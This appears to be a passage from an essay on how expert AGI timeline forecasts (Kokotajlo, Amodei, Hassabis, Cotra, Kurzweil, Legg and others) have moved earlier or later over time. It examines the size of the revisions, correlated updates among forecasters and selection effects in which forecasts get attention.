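Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts are harder to compare. His 2070 median for 2018 is inferred from a 30% chance by 2040, and his 2050 median for early 2020 from a 40% chance by 2040, so a rise of ten percentage points appears as a twenty-year change in the median. His November 2020 forecast of 2030 referred to a "point of no return", not to AGI. He had clearly come to expect much faster AI progress, but the exact change in years is unknown.

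Forecasts moved later in 2025, but by less than newspapers suggested. The year in the scenario's title, 2027, was its authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared that mode with medians from the new forecasts. That comparison makes Kokotajlo's forecast appear to move about three and a half years later. His median at publication was 2028, so his median moved about two and a half years.

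Most of that movement had little to do with time passing. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a shift of three to five years in the date for full coding automation mainly to a better model. In the old model, AI sped up AI research too much before it could fully automate coding. The paper adds that these improvements changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did. Correcting a mistake can move a date in either direction, and there is no reason to expect a similar correction every year. If the forecasters were simply keeping AGI a few years away, their dates would move later every year.

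In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding agents had improved faster than expected. The main measure was the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year (at an 80% success rate), because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Both authors' AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

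The forecasts changed less in the summer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two new ways of estimating when coding would be automated, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. It also redefined the forecasts, which from August assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. AI Futures Project acknowledges that earlier forecasts were unclear about this and that some authors were already assuming it. An author who had previously allowed for a slowdown would get an earlier date from the new assumption alone.

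The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

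All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so the group's median is near the end of 2027. This is within about six months of the date Kokotajlo gave in December 2022. His 2022 and 2026 forecasts are therefore close, although in between his date moved more than three years later and then most of the way back.

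Kokotajlo's revisions come in runs. His date moved earlier several times up to 2022, later several times in 2025, and earlier at every update in 2026. Nordhaus found similar runs among economic forecasters who reacted too slowly to news. But Kokotajlo's date has changed direction only twice, and he often revised it more than once in response to the same development, so his record isn't enough to show that he could have predicted his next revision.

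### Company leaders and people with fixed dates

Other well-known forecasters have left fewer dates, and some of the dates don't refer to the same thing:

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slope | Are they comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988: 2010 | 1999: 2040 | 2.7 | Doubtful: the first may refer to hardware alone |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999: 2029 | 2024: 2029 | 0 | Yes, but neither is a stated median |
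| Shane Legg | About 2000: late 2020s | November 2026: before 2028 | About 0 | Roughly: the second is for "Minimal AGI" |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020: 2052 | 2022: 2040 | −6 | Yes: both are medians for transformative AI |
| Dario Amodei | August 2023: 2–3 years | April 2025: 2–3 years | 1 | No: the later milestone is harder |
| Demis Hassabis | Spring 2025: 5–10 years | October 2026: 2–3 years | −2 | Roughly: both are ranges without probabilities |

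Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the usual example of someone whose date keeps moving later. In a podcast in August 2023, he expected something that sounded much like AGI in two to three years, and critics noted that it was still two to three years away twenty months later. The midpoints of the two ranges give a slope of exactly 1, but the ranges are too rough to fix it that precisely. The first runs from August 2025 to August 2026 and the second from April 2027 to April 2028, so the date moved later by 8 to 32 months, and the slope could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6. The critics are right that the date moved, since the ranges don't overlap.

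The milestone changed as well. In 2023 Amodei described a model that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Anthropic's later forecast, for early 2027, is for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. A person could hold both views at once, so the later forecast isn't necessarily a revision of the earlier one. It's unclear how likely Anthropic thought its date was. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds that some of the company's statements imply a probability above 50%, while others sound less confident. Because the forecast gives a fixed date rather than "two to three years", it can be proved wrong, and Redwood expected events to have clearly refuted it by the middle of 2027.

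Predicted events can happen somewhat late without always staying the same distance away. Todd suggests that what company leaders expect within six months will happen in six to eighteen, and that someone using this rule would have done "pretty well" over the past year and a half. No such rule could work under Platt's law, because the events would never happen.

Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, has moved the other way. In spring 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal article *'It's Soon'* reported that he expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". The slope is negative whichever ends of the two ranges one compares, ranging from about −0.3 to −4.

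Cotra's median moved twelve years earlier in the two years after her report. By 2022 it was eighteen years away, although Yudkowsky had predicted that estimates like hers would stay thirty years away. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks. Seven weeks later METR's estimate was already about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. Time horizons alone don't give a new date for transformative AI.

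Kurzweil's date of 2029 is the clearest case of a forecast that hasn't receded. In 1999 it was thirty years away, which would have looked suspicious under Platt's law. He kept the date, so by 2024 it was only five years away. Legg, another founder of DeepMind, also settled on the late 2020s in about 2000, and has long been associated with 2028. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that he called the 65% figure provisional. Taken literally, it puts his median before 2028, slightly earlier than his previous date. Each year that passes without advanced AI should, by itself, push a forecast later, so both men must have grown more optimistic or ignored the passing years.

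Moravec's slope falls from 2.7 to 1.1 if his first date was 2028 instead of 2010. Good's revision between 1962 and 1970 has a slope of 2. In both of these older cases, the forecasts moved later, and by more than Platt's law predicts.

### Shared news

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) is the broadest comparison of how individuals revised their forecasts. It tracks thirteen people, the Metaculus crowd and FutureSearch itself from 2023 to April 2026. The people included had published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty. The forecasts are for when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans, although FutureSearch concedes that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters.

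From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd all moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved earlier. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four points in time to keep the chart simple, so a "late 2025" forecast may date from January 2026. Slopes calculated from the chart would therefore be unreliable, but the directions are probably right.

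Such agreement would be remarkable if the forecasters were independent. If eight people each had an even chance of moving earlier or later, they would all move in the same direction only once in 128 times. But they were reacting to the same AI models, benchmarks and company announcements. If n people's revisions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as informative as that of

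n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. With fifteen forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this is fewer than two. With a correlation of 0.8 it is about 1.2. The tracker is good evidence that expert opinion moved in both directions within three years, but it contains little more evidence about forecasters' habits than a single careful history would.

The forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the thirteen, wrote *AI 2027* together. Kokotajlo changed his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. That August he gave the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Jurkovic and Greenblatt are also on the chart. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland partly attributes his move to 2035 in mid-2024 to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. One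 person's new argument can therefore lead to several revisions on the chart.

Forecasters responded quickly to METR's report of November 2026. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) calls it strong evidence for an earlier date, because AI was already speeding up AI research more than Davidson had expected. His paper concerns the automation of AI research, a different milestone from the AGI of his 2021 report, so comparing the two can't show how fast his forecast date has moved. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, among others who reconsidered their dates that month.

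Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought many people should have made them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were working. FutureSearch had admitted something similar in April, writing of feeling that it knew which way the next revision would go. Forecasters who feel that way are probably reacting too slowly, which in 2026 would have made their dates too late.

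The news may also have moved forecasts too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely confirmed METR's findings, became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He objects that the report is evidence only about how soon AI will automate AI research. Whether such an AI would quickly match experts in every other field is a separate question, and it is mostly this step that people with later dates dispute. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, forecasters will have to reverse some of November's revisions, and a later date in 2027 could simply mean that they had overreacted in 2026.

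Revisions also attract more attention than steady forecasts. Newspapers reported Kokotajlo's later date in early 2026 under headlines about a delay, but they don't report each year that Kurzweil still expects AI in 2029. FutureSearch includes only people with two or more precise forecasts, which also favours those who revise. According to its page, most famous people in AI neither give precise dates nor update them. This selection would make forecasts in general look less stable than they are.

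A different selection effect makes fixed dates look more reliable than they are. A forecaster who chose 2005 had to revise the date or stop forecasting once that year passed, so the only fixed dates left in 2026 are those still in the future. Kurzweil and Legg picked late enough dates. No list exists of everyone who made a firm forecast in 2000, so the forecasters whose dates have already passed can't be counted.
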